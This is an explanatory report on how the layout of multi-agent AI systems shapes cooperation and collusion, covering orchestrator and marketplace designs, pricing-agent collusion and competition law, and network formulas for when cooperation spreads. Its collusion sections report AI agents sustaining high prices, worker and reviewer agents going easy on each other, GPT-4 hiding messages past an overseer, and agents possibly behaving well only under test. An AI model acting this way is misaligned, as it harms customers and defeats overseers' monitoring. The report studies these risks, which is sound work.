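# Designing who interacts with whom among AI agents: cooperation, error spread and collusion

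## What a designer of agent interactions can control

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that acts in repeated steps. It runs a search, makes an offer or sends a message, reads what comes back and acts again. Several agents whose actions affect one another's results form a multi-agent system, and whoever runs that system decides how they meet. A developer may do this on purpose, by writing into the code which agent reports to which, or by default, by letting every agent approach every other. The practical question is whether choosing who meets, sees and talks to whom can produce cooperation that people want, and at what risk.

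Agents can create risks by cooperating too much as well as too little. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market). A designer who makes cooperation easier helps prevent the first two but may encourage collusion. The survey also lists network effects as a risk factor, because a small change in who connects to whom can sometimes change the behaviour of a whole group. In 2025 it described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, but examples are now easy to find.

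### Three common layouts

The layout of a system of agents is the full pattern of who interacts with whom, who can observe whom and who can message whom. Many of the systems companies have built so far roughly follow one of three layouts.

In the first, an orchestrator splits a task, hands the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial example, Claude's Research feature. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and creates subagents, typically three to five at a time. It gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and limits on its task. The subagents search separately and report back. The lead agent then writes the answer or creates more subagents, and a final agent adds the citations. In the June 2025 version, the subagents could not coordinate with each other,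 and the lead agent could not steer them once they had started, so coordination depended on the written assignments. When these were vague, the subagents' work overlapped. In one case, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

In a marketplace, agents buy and sell for different owners and any agent may deal with any other, so there is no centre. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small marketplace for real goods. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees an agent each, with a budget of $100, and let the agents post listings, haggle and close deals in a channel of the office messaging system. Nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, for objects that included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The owners then exchanged the goods in person. This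 was a one-week pilot among volunteers from a single company, so it shows that the layout works mechanically but is weak evidence of how a standing market between strangers would behave.

In the third layout, agents form groups and interact mostly within them, only occasionally with outsiders. The largest approximation so far is Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that opened in January 2026 for agents to post on while people watched. By its own figures, the site had roughly 2.8 million registered agents and nearly 19,000 topic communities when Meta bought it (TechRadar, *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) puts the number of active agents far lower, at about 185,000.

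Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, reconstructed who had replied to whom from the posts available five days after Moltbook opened, which gave them 17,417 agents and 161,320 one-way links. They compared this network with random ones in which each agent had as many links as in the real one. The real network split into groups much more clearly, and its groups were more equal in size. An algorithm found these groups from the replies, so they may not match the site's topic communities. It is unclear how much of the pattern the agents produced themselves. Hou and Ji note that owners' prompts and the platform's design may account for some of it, and TechRadar cites reporting that people appeared to be directing individual posts. Moltbook is therefore decent evidence that agents can end up in this layout at scale, but we can infer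 little from it about what they would choose if left alone.

### Three networks in one system

"Who is connected to whom" can mean three things. The interaction network shows who plays, trades or works with whom, and therefore whose actions affect whose results. The observation network shows who can see whose past actions, and the communication network shows who can send messages to whom.

A small example shows how much the interaction, observation and communication networks can differ. Five agents, A to E, form a ring in which each deals only with its two neighbours: A with B and E, B with A and C, and so on. In each round, every agent decides separately for each neighbour whether to give up 1 point so that the neighbour gains 3. At the end of the round, it learns only its own total. The ring is the interaction network. If the operator publishes only A's past choices, the observation network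 is four arrows pointing at A, including two from C and D, which never deal with A. If only B and D can exchange messages, the communication network is a single link between two agents that don't deal with each other but both deal with C.

If everyone gives, each agent receives 6 and gives 2, for a net result of 4. C's neighbours, B and D, can agree by message to take turns giving C nothing. C then receives 3 a round, its net result drops from 4 to 1, and it cannot tell which neighbour held back. If the operator adds an observation link from C to B, C can see whether B gave, work out from its total whether D did, and stop giving to whichever of them skipped. The link exposes the scheme even though the operator has left the ring and the message channel unchanged.

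Working systems differ in the same way. Every subagent in Anthropic's Research feature contributes to one shared answer, so all of them affect the result, but messages run only between the lead agent and each subagent. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) separated the networks for an experiment. Their ten agents all played the same game together and could not send messages. The researchers varied only which agents could observe which others, from no observation links to all 90 possible ones.

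Engineers have mostly concentrated on the communication network. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard division into four shapes: layered (each stage passes its output forward), centralised (everything goes through a hub), decentralised (peers talk directly) and a shared message pool (everyone posts to and reads from a common board). The Research feature is centralised, while Project Deal's trading channel resembles a shared pool. One reason to prefer a hub is that it reduces traffic. *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that traffic in a fully connected network grows with the square of the number of agents, and that a star or a tree avoids this but somewhat reduces sharing. Ten agents need 45 two-way links to be fully connected and only 9 to form a star.

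### Who holds which lever

The developer of a closed system has the most control, because it writes the prompts, picks the models and can set all three networks. But some of that control passes to the agents. Anthropic's lead agent decides how many subagents to create, and early versions created as many as 50 for a simple question. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the prompt: one agent for plain fact-finding, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. It also warns that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the subagents behave.

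The operator of an open platform decides who may join, what the platform publishes about each agent, who may message whom and in what order agents act. In Project Deal, for instance, Anthropic set up the channel and had it call on agents at random. But an operator often cannot redraw the interaction network. Ilami and Heydari argue that this network usually comes with the task, as the counterparties in a market or the firms in a supply chain do, and that observation is what a designer can still change when partners and incentives are fixed. That seems right for platforms that connect independent parties, but less so for a site whose own ranking or matching system largely determines who meets whom. Observation also depends on reliable identities, because a record of an agent's past conduct is worth little if others could have impersonated that agent. Soon after Moltbook opened, according to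 TechRadar, a badly configured database exposed 1.5 million access keys, with which anyone could have impersonated any agent on the site.

An owner of a single agent chooses whether it joins, which model runs it and what instructions it gets, perhaps including whom to approach or refuse. Project Deal offers some evidence that the model matters more than the instructions. Some owners asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on the price once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices those owners had named. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, owners got either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at random. Across all four versions, Opus earned $2.68 more as the seller of a given item and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, compared with a median price of $12.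 Owners in a real market would choose and pay for the model themselves, but they would still have little say over the market's layout.

### Degree, modularity and rewiring

An agent's degree, written k, is its number of neighbours in a given network. In the ring above, every agent has degree 2 in the interaction network. In the communication network, B and D have degree 1 and the other agents have degree 0. When links have a direction, as in observation, we count incoming and outgoing links separately. For example, four agents see A, but A sees nobody.

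A modular network consists of dense groups with few links between them. The usual measure is modularity, Q. It takes the share of links that fall inside groups and subtracts the share one would expect there if each agent kept its degree and the links otherwise ran at random. In the notation that Hou and Ji use,

Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs i, j in the same group, m is the number of links, and A_ij is 1 if i and j have a link and 0 if not. Take two triangles of agents with a single link between them. Six of the seven links lie inside a triangle. Each triangle holds half of all link ends, so chance alone would put ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½ of the links inside. Q is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. For comparison, the ten-agent observation networks that Ilami and Heydari built ranged from 0.10, for a well-mixed one, to 0.45, for two tight groups with a bridge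 between them.

Rewiring means changing who has a link to whom while the system runs. Agents can do this themselves by replacing one partner with another, or the platform can do it for them. Rewiring a communication network is easy when agents exchange plain text, because, as Yuan and colleagues observe, messages only need to go to a different address and nothing inside the models has to change. But rewiring an interaction network can mean ending a contract or finding a new supplier.

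### Four games

Researchers usually study cooperation through small games, which reduce a situation to a few choices and a payoff for each combination. Four of them cover most of the work on layouts.

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, while a defector keeps its money. If c is 1 and b is 3, two cooperators gain 2 each, two defectors get 0, and a cooperator who meets a defector loses 1 while the defector gains 3. An agent does better by 1 if it defects, whatever its partner does, so two self-interested agents who meet only once both defect and get 0. On a network, an agent that cooperates with all of its k neighbours pays kc, so the cost of cooperating rises with the number of neighbours.

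The public-goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In Ilami and Heydari's version, each of ten agents holds 20 tokens and puts any number into a pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 5 and divide it equally among the ten. Each token contributed therefore returns 5 tokens to the group but only half a token to the agent that gave it. If all ten give everything, each ends the round with 100. If one keeps its tokens while the other nine give everything, it ends with 110 and the others with 90. If all ten keep their tokens, each ends with 20.

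In a stag hunt nobody gains by cheating, and the obstacle is doubt about what the others will do. Suppose each of ten agents hunts either stag or hare. Hunting hare yields 12 for certain, while hunting stag yields 20 if all ten choose it and nothing otherwise. Both outcomes where everyone makes the same choice are stable, because no agent can do better by switching alone. Stag yields more on average only if the chance that all nine others choose it exceeds 12/20, or 60 per cent. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 94.5 per cent likely to choose stag. Making the others' choices more predictable can therefore help, which is not generally true in the first two games.

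A congestion game rewards agents for doing different things. In the best-known example, ten agents each decide whether to go to a bar. Going pays 10 if at most six go and −2 if more do, while staying at home pays 1. The group's total payoff is highest, at 64, when six go. It falls to −11 with seven and −20 with all ten. An agent that copies a successful neighbour may be the seventh to go, and even the best outcome is unequal, since six agents get 10 and four get 1.

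These payoffs don't count effects on anyone outside the game. Suppose two sellers play the donation game, and "cooperate" means not undercutting the other. Each gives up 1 in sales and spares its rival a loss of 3, so both end up 2 better off than in a price war. Two neighbours who help each other would get the same payoffs, but the sellers' cooperation makes customers pay higher prices.

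## Deciding whose cooperation is wanted

A game's payoffs cover only its players, so a designer should work out how cooperation would affect outsiders before choosing a network.

### Adding up the effects

To decide whose cooperation is wanted, the designer lists every party the agents' conduct affects, inside or outside the game, estimates how much better or worse off each would be if the agents cooperated, and adds up the results.

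Suppose two shops have agents that play a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. In one version, an agent cooperates by lending the other shop spare stock, which doesn't harm outsiders. In another, it cooperates by not undercutting the other shop's prices, and customers lose 6 in total if both agents cooperate.

| Party | Both lend stock | Neither undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A | +2 | +2 |
| Shop B | +2 | +2 |
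| Customers | 0 | −6 |
| Total | +4 | −2 |

A designer who looked only at the agents' scores would see two successes, but society is 2 worse off when the shops keep their prices high.

The same calculation applies to a single act of cooperation, which adds b − c to the agents' total. If the act harms outsiders by e, the overall effect is b − c − e. This is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 for lending stock and 3 − 1 − 3 = −1 for not undercutting. Over N such acts the effect is N(b − c − e), so a layout that doubles the amount of cooperation also doubles the net harm when e is larger than b − c.

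*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives a less artificial example, using a standard model of two rival sellers whose products cost them $1 a unit. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price once, is about $1.47. The price that maximises their joint profit is about $1.93. The higher price raises each seller's profit from $22.30 to $33.75 a period, a gain of about $23 for the pair, while sales fall from 94 units to 73. The customers who still buy pay 45 cents more per unit, or about $33 in total, which is already more than the sellers gain. If we also count the lost sales, customers lose about $39 under the model's demand formula, and sellers and customers together are about $16 worse off.

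Adding up in this way treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which a designer may reject if the customers are much poorer than the sellers. The answer also depends on what the shops would have done otherwise. If neither would have cut its price, the agents' restraint costs customers nothing.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion has no universal definition. Hammond and colleagues explain that the word usually describes parties secretly working together in a way that harms someone else. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't. In a market, tacit collusion means sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price.

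Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion more broadly, as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their definition doesn't require intent, which is hard to ascribe to a simple trading program, and it includes cooperation that is legal or between agents that aren't rivals. Many proposals for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system checking another. If a worker agent and the agent that reviews its work go easy on each other, they are colluding in this broader sense, and the operator is the outsider who loses.

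The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may also be less clear for AI agents than for people. Two agents can make matching choices because they are built on the same model, even if neither has ever messaged the other. It is unclear whether to call this tacit collusion, a form of communication or coincidence.

The broad definition does not specify who has to find the cooperation unwanted. The owners of two colluding sellers presumably welcome it. So to apply the definition, we have to go back to the tally and decide whose losses count.

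### The boundary problem

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation the "boundary problem". Part of the difficulty is that the evidence can be ambiguous. If ten sellers' agents raise their prices on the same morning, they may be colluding, running on the same model, or reacting to a rise in wholesale costs. To tell these apart, an assessor needs a baseline for how competing agents would behave in that market, and a new kind of market may not have one. Missing real collusion does harm, but agents that face heavy penalties for anything resembling coordination may also stop cooperating in legitimate ways. The paper is conceptual and does not test any of this, but the problem seems real. Three signs could help an assessor tell collusion from cooperation: secrecy,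 harm to outsiders, and whether the agents are on the same side of a market.

Secrecy is a poor test of collusion, although it is part of the usual definition. A buyer's agent does nothing wrong by hiding the most it would pay, and sellers can coordinate publicly. Idowu and colleagues describe a European case in which container shipping companies publicly announced future price rises. The European Commission treated the announcements as signals to competitors, and in 2016 the companies committed to stop publishing price intentions that did not bind them. Secrecy is more useful as a warning. Agents that conceal their dealings from their own operator deserve a closer look, but the operator can't count on noticing. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 hid messages in innocent-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time. Older models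 succeeded less often.

Harm to outsiders is a better test of whether cooperation is unwanted, but harm to some of them is not enough. If two small firms' agents share delivery vans and cut their prices, a third firm loses business while customers gain. We need to add up everyone's gains and losses and compare the total with a baseline. German petrol stations provide an unusually good comparison, because they had long sold the same product when many of them adopted adaptive pricing algorithms around 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 per cent in markets with two stations, and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets generally. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. Whether or not the algorithms colluded, the higher prices drivers paid count as a loss in the total.

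The easiest sign to check is whether the agents are on the same side of the market. Markets exist so that buyers and sellers can make agreements. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose agents that would negotiate for creators and users over access to copyrighted works, credit and payment. If a songwriter's agent and a film company's agent agree on a fee, both owners presumably benefit. If the agents of all the large music publishers agree among themselves on a minimum fee, they have formed a cartel. But agents on the same side can also cooperate usefully, for example by agreeing on a common licence format that saves users time. And a contract between a supplier and its customer, who are on opposite sides, can weaken competition between that customer and its rivals. That possibility is the central issue in the RealPage litigation discussed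 below.

A reasonable working rule is that when agents of rival firms coordinate on prices, output or who serves which customers, their owners should have to show that outsiders do not lose. Other cooperation can go ahead unless the tally shows a loss.

### What competition law reaches

The law in most countries prohibits agreements between competitors to limit competition, but generally allows a firm to keep its own price high because it expects its rivals to do the same, a practice known as conscious parallelism (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*). A judge can order firms to stop meeting, but can hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices. The paper quotes a US appeals court, which said in 1988 that such pricing is not desirable, but that it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it.

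The large fines are for contact between companies. Idowu and colleagues list fines of 2.93 billion euros for European truck makers in 2016 and 329 million euros for Delivery Hero and Glovo in 2025. The two delivery companies had agreed not to poach each other's employees, exchanged sensitive information and divided up markets. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out that authorities could also use existing law to prosecute two firms whose chatbots emailed each other to fix prices.

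Shared pricing software is harder to classify. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords programs that recommend rents. In July 2026, the Justice Department set out its theory in papers about a proposed settlement with one landlord, Willow Bridge. The Department says that landlords who license the software and supply it with private lease data have entered into agreements with RealPage on how to price, understanding that this will likely align their rents with those of competing landlords. On this theory, the communication network between landlords can have no links, because the program receives data from all of them.

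The federal case against RealPage ended without a ruling on that theory. RealPage consented to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without a trial, a decision on any issue of fact or law, or an admission. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the deal by May 2026, according to Dixon (2026) in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The main terms restrict the data the software can use. RealPage may not use real-time private data to set rents or train its algorithms on leases less than 12 months old, according to Fox 9's *Minneapolis rent price-fixing lawsuit settlement proposed by DOJ*. The company must also ensure that certain software features do not help competing landlords align their prices, according to the Justice Department's summary.

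Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some states' claims have continued after the federal settlement. WSOC-TV confirmed with North Carolina's attorney general that the state was continuing its own case (*RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*), and a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made their claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). These cases give operators of shared pricing tools good reason to be careful, but the settlements do not decide whether using such a tool amounts to an agreement.

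Legislators can also change what a plaintiff has to show. California's Assembly Bill 325, signed in 2025, protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct, explicit evidence of a conspiracy, according to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*. That should help plaintiffs whose evidence is a pattern of pricing.

Carissimo and colleagues suggest testing for collusion by asking whether the firms tuned their algorithms jointly. In their simulation, two designers each choose the settings of a simple learning program, such as how fast it learns and how often it experiments, and the programs then compete on price for 40,000 rounds. The researchers ran all one million pairs of settings. When each designer picked the best reply to the other's choice, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Strongly collusive prices required settings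 that at least one designer could have changed to its own benefit, which suggests that somebody chose them for the pair. The researchers conclude that high prices of this kind are explicit collusion, carried out through the choice of settings. They also oppose banning every algorithm that responds to rivals' past prices, since independently tuned programs would do customers little harm.

This test is attractive for a platform that gives pricing tools to its own sellers, but it seems less useful for language-model agents. The simulated programs chose among seven prices and remembered only their opponent's last one, whereas two firms can now buy the same ready-made model and use it without tuning it. If agents running on that model then keep prices high, both firms would pass the joint-tuning test.

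### Whether agents should face a stricter rule

The law usually allows two petrol stations across the road from each other to match prices by watching each other's signs. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that AI agents should not be given the same freedom. It proposes that a reasoning agent (one that writes out its thinking before it acts) should have to pass a test of its behaviour before it is allowed to make market decisions. Firms that use such agents would have to show that the agents do not undermine competition.

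In the supporting experiments, two copies of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 controlled the two sellers described earlier. The researchers measured collusion by profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the joint-monopoly profit. Prices began near the competitive level. Over 300 periods, agents told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average and reached a profit gain of 0.44. Agents also told to avoid collusion charged more, $1.90 on average, but had a lower profit gain of 0.19.

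The paper describes this as collusion that persists despite instructions, which seems too strong. The margin of error on 0.19 includes zero, and the paper says that the agents had become less rational. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of instruction. The result is better evidence that small models misunderstand such instructions than that reasoning agents in general will collude despite them, though the distinction hardly matters to customers, who paid more either way.

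A different experiment gives a stronger reason to test behaviour. By altering the model's internal activity while it was writing, the researchers could move it from nearly competitive pricing (a profit gain of 0.01) to heavy collusion (0.78). Another model read the written reasoning and put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent across that range. Seven different models used as judges also failed to track the change. If this holds more widely, an investigator could learn little from an agent's reasoning about whether it is colluding, and the firm's instructions may show no sign of collusion either.

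The main argument for a stricter rule is that the law's reasons for tolerating parallel pricing by people apply less well to agents. According to the paper, the law tolerates it only because people find it hard to sustain without talking, and courts find it hard to prove or prevent. Agents can sustain it without communicating, so the tolerance loses much of its justification. The court's reasoning in 1988 fits this argument quite well, because the court objected to the lack of a workable remedy. Courts can order a firm to change or replace a program, which they can't do with a manager's expectations.

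Critics can reply that a rule that lets people match a rival's price but forbids programs to do so distorts competition between firms that use people to set prices and firms that use programs. They can add that simulated duopolies leave out uncertain demand, differing costs and new competitors, and that courts already know how to infer coordination from economic evidence. The paper answers that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as predictable seasons and stable sets of competitors, and that a court can't tell from high prices alone who caused them. These answers are fair, but they show only that the simulations could err in either direction. Much depends on how agents come to sustain high prices, and in which markets.

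It seems right to test agents more strictly than people, because testers can run an agent through hundreds of markets before it sells anything, which they can't do with a manager. It is harder to defend presuming that every firm with a reasoning agent intends to collude, because the results vary so much between models.

The paper leaves a full certification scheme for later but lists what one would need. Testers would keep the test markets off the public internet and refresh them often. They would judge an agent by its prices and profits against varied opponents, including copies of itself. To pass, the agent would have to price sensibly near the competitive level, so one that overcharged and lost money would fail. The certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions, and retraining the agent or adding to those instructions would void it.

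That last condition could be a heavy burden for a small shop that adjusts its agent every week. A certificate would also mean little if an agent could recognise a test and price competitively only during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in tests but not on the road. The paper concedes that nobody can measure collusive profit directly in a real market, where demand is unknown. A regulator would have to trust that good behaviour in the simulated markets carries over to real ones.

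## Calculating which networks favour cooperation

A designer who knows whose cooperation to encourage can use methods from mathematical biology to calculate which networks favour it. Mathematical biologists model populations in which individuals copy successful behaviour, and work out how likely a single cooperator's behaviour is to take over a group of defectors. The results are exact only for agents that behave as the model assumes.

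### How the model works

The model places N agents on a fixed network. Each agent either cooperates with all of its neighbours or defects against all of them, and it remembers nothing. The model then repeats three steps:

1. Every agent plays the donation game with each neighbour. Its score is its average payoff per neighbour.
2. One agent, picked at random, leaves its place.
3. The neighbours of the empty place compete to fill it. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to 1 + δ × its score, and the winner puts a copy of itself there.

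Biologists call this death-birth updating, but no agent has to die. We can also read the last two steps as a random agent reconsidering its behaviour and copying a neighbour, with a preference for neighbours that score well. The number δ sets the strength of that preference. Most of the exact results assume weak selection, which means that δ is very small and scores only slightly affect which neighbour the agent copies.

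Eventually everybody cooperates or everybody defects. If scores made no difference, cooperation would spread from a lone cooperator in a random place to all N agents with probability 1/N. A network favours cooperation if scores raise that probability above 1/N.

A long ring, where each agent has two neighbours, shows why having few neighbours helps cooperation. Suppose a row of cooperators borders a row of defectors. For simplicity, each agent's payoff is its total from both neighbours. If the defector at the border leaves, a cooperator and a defector compete for its place. The cooperator has b − 2c, because it helps both neighbours but only one helps it, and the defector has 0. If the cooperator at the border leaves instead, the competing cooperator has 2b − 2c and the competing defector has b. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b − 2c in both cases, so cooperation tends to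 spread if b/c is greater than 2.

With more neighbours, the sum changes on one side only. Copies land next to the agents that made them, so cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, a cooperator competing for a place has on average about one more cooperating neighbour than a defector competing for it. That extra neighbour is worth b, but the cooperator pays c to all k of its neighbours. Cooperation therefore needs

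b/c > k.

Ohtsuki and colleagues published this rule in 2006, and Chen, McAvoy and Nowak restate it with later refinements in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016). With b = 3 and c = 1, a large ring favours cooperation, but a large grid where each agent has four neighbours does not.

### The general formula

The rule b/c > k covers large regular networks, in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, k. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for any network. The method traces an agent's behaviour back to the neighbour it copied, then to the neighbour that agent copied, and so on. This chain of ancestors is a random walk across the network. Two agents behave alike if their chains have met, so the average time two walks take to meet, called their coalescence time,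 measures how long two agents are likely to differ.

Let τ_ij be the coalescence time of two walkers that start at agents i and j. At each step one of the two, chosen by a coin toss, moves to a random neighbour. If i and j are the same agent, τ_ij is 0. Otherwise

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_h (p_ih τ_hj + p_jh τ_ih),

where p_ih is the chance that a walker at i moves next to h. A network of 100 agents gives 4,950 such equations, which a computer solves quickly. The critical ratio is then

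(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁),

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average coalescence times between the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. The walk starts at an agent picked in proportion to its number of links. It may double back, so a two-step walk can end where it began, and that case counts as a time of 0.

A cooperator's rivals for an empty place are two steps away, on the other side of that place, so t₂ reflects how long a cooperator bears the cost while a rival does not. The cooperator's own neighbours are one step away, and its rivals' neighbours are three steps away. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the cooperator gets more help than its rivals do and a large enough b will outweigh the cost, but if t₃ is not larger, no b is large enough.

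The formula is exact only for weak selection. Allen and colleagues simulated four kinds of 100-agent network in which cooperating lowered an agent's chances by 2.5 per cent, and the predicted thresholds were still very accurate.

On a regular network the times are simple: t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. The critical ratio becomes

(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

For agents with four neighbours each, this gives:

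| Agents (N) | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 98 | 122 | about 4.3 |
| 20 | 19 | 18 | 22 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 9.5 | 16 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | none |

The ratio approaches k in large networks but rises steeply in small ones, and a regular network can favour cooperation only if it has more than 2k agents. In a small group, a cooperator's rivals are often also the agents it helps. If five agents all deal with one another, each gift helps every rival equally and only the giver bears the cost. The formula gives −4 for this group. Allen and colleagues take a negative value to mean that the network favours spite, which is harming others at a cost to oneself. Here an agent would gain by accepting a cost of 1 to inflict a total harm of more than 4.

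So a designer who puts a handful of agents in a closed team, where every agent interacts with every other, may prevent cooperation. Unlike people in small teams, whom we usually expect to cooperate, the model's agents don't remember who helped them.

### Many small groups and strong ties

Small groups do much better when there are many of them with occasional contact. Defectors still do well inside each group, but a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors, so its members win more of the rare contests between groups. Allen and colleagues give a formula for n equal groups with very rare contact:

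(b/c)* = (N − 2)(N − n) / (Nn − 2N + 2n).

If a platform splits 100 agents into 50 pairs, the critical ratio is 1, so any cooperation with a net benefit can spread. The ratio rises to about 3.1 for groups of four, about 10.8 for groups of ten, and 2,401 for two groups of 50. A modular network therefore helps only if the modules are small and numerous, and two departments with a bridge between them are close to the worst case. The formula assumes that contact between groups is very rare, so cooperation could take a long time to spread.

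An operator that can't remove links may still be able to change how often agents use them. Suppose that each agent in a large network has four ordinary neighbours and one regular partner, with which it deals w times as often as with each neighbour. The critical ratio is then (w + 4)²/(w² + 4). It is 5 if agents deal with partners and neighbours equally often (w = 1), 3.2 if w is 4, and about 1.9 if w is 10. Even a fully connected group of 100, which otherwise never favours cooperation, can do so if each agent deals with one partner more than 12 times as often as with anyone else. At 100 times as often, the critical ratio is about 4.1.

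These results depend on p, the chance that an agent's randomly chosen neighbour would choose that agent back. Both choices are weighted by how often the agents deal with each other. On large networks where no single agent dominates, the critical ratio is 1 divided by a weighted average of p. With k equal neighbours, p is 1/k, which gives the original rule. A matching system that keeps pairing the same agents raises p without cutting anybody off, which seems the most practical advice from this theory.

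### Whether clustering matters

The formula for regular networks contains only N and k, so the critical ratio doesn't depend on whether an agent's neighbours are also connected to each other. A hundred agents in twenty nearly closed groups of five have a critical ratio of about 4.3, the same as a hundred agents with four random neighbours each. This goes against the common intuition that cooperators need tight clusters to survive.

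This result applies to a single cooperator, or to several placed at random, but a designer can choose where to place them. Chen and colleagues derived the critical ratio for any starting arrangement on a regular network. They treated scores as favouring cooperation if the scores raise its chance of taking over above the cooperators' initial share of the agents. They found that placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the ratio, while cooperators at least three steps apart never do better than a single one. On some small networks, adding cooperators in the wrong places makes a finite ratio infinite.

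*Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (Richter, 2018) found the same contrast in samples of up to 10,000 regular networks for each combination of N and k, with 8 to 14 agents. Networks with the same N and k all gave the same result when they started with one cooperator, but their results varied when they started with two or more.

Richter (2019), in *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs*, searched for the networks that most favour cooperation. He examined every regular network of 6 to 14 agents in which each agent had at least three neighbours, and tried every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors on each one. For 14 agents with seven neighbours each, there are more than 21 million networks, each with 16,382 mixed arrangements. Networks with three neighbours per agent favoured cooperation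 most. When agents had few neighbours, the best networks consisted of blocks joined through one or two agents, and contained short loops, such as triangles, but no long ones. The best arrangements put the cooperators together in a block.

One of the winning networks has ten agents with four neighbours each, split into two groups of five. Each group is almost fully connected, and two links join the groups. For a single cooperator on this network, the formula gives a critical ratio of 16. If one whole group starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, Richter's result implies a critical ratio of 4.9. With eight agents and four neighbours each, the best arrangement lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 10.

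So clustering matters on small regular networks if the operator can choose which agents start out cooperative. An operator that adds a few cooperative agents to a small system should probably keep them together. Their placement hardly matters on large networks, where Chen and colleagues show that the ratio approaches k for every arrangement.

### Altering a few links

Regular networks are rare in practice, and on uneven ones a few links can decide the result. The clearest example is a star, in which one hub deals with many leaves and the leaves deal only with the hub. A star never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. Every leaf receives the same amount from the hub, so a defecting leaf always scores c more than a cooperating one and has the advantage when the hub's place becomes empty. In the formula, t₃ equals t₁ because every walk with an odd number of steps leads from the hub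 to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub.

Linking the hubs of two large stars brings the critical ratio down to 5/2. A leaf always copies its hub, because it has no other neighbour, so each star tends to behave as a unit. When one star cooperates and the other defects, cooperation has the advantage whichever hub is being replaced. If it is the defecting hub, its own leaves have scored nothing, while the cooperating hub has scored nearly b − c. If it is the cooperating hub, its leaves have scored b − c and the defecting hub almost nothing. Even with only five leaves on each star, the critical ratio is about 2.8.

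For m large stars whose hubs are all linked to one another, Allen and colleagues find a critical ratio of

(3m − 1) / (2m − 2).

The ratio is 2 for three stars and about 1.6 for ten, and it approaches 3/2 as the number of stars grows. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, get the same expression when the hubs form a ring, so the hubs don't all need direct links to each other. It matters more that the stars are similar in size. They also find that the ratio for a pair of stars is lowest when the two are equal in size, and their formula gives about 4.5 when one star has ten times as many leaves as the other.

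Other repairs to a star work less well. Linking the leaves in pairs gives a large star a critical ratio of 8, and linking them in a ring around the hub gives about 7.7. Joining two stars leaf to leaf gives a ratio of 14/5, and joining a leaf of one to the hub of the other gives 3.

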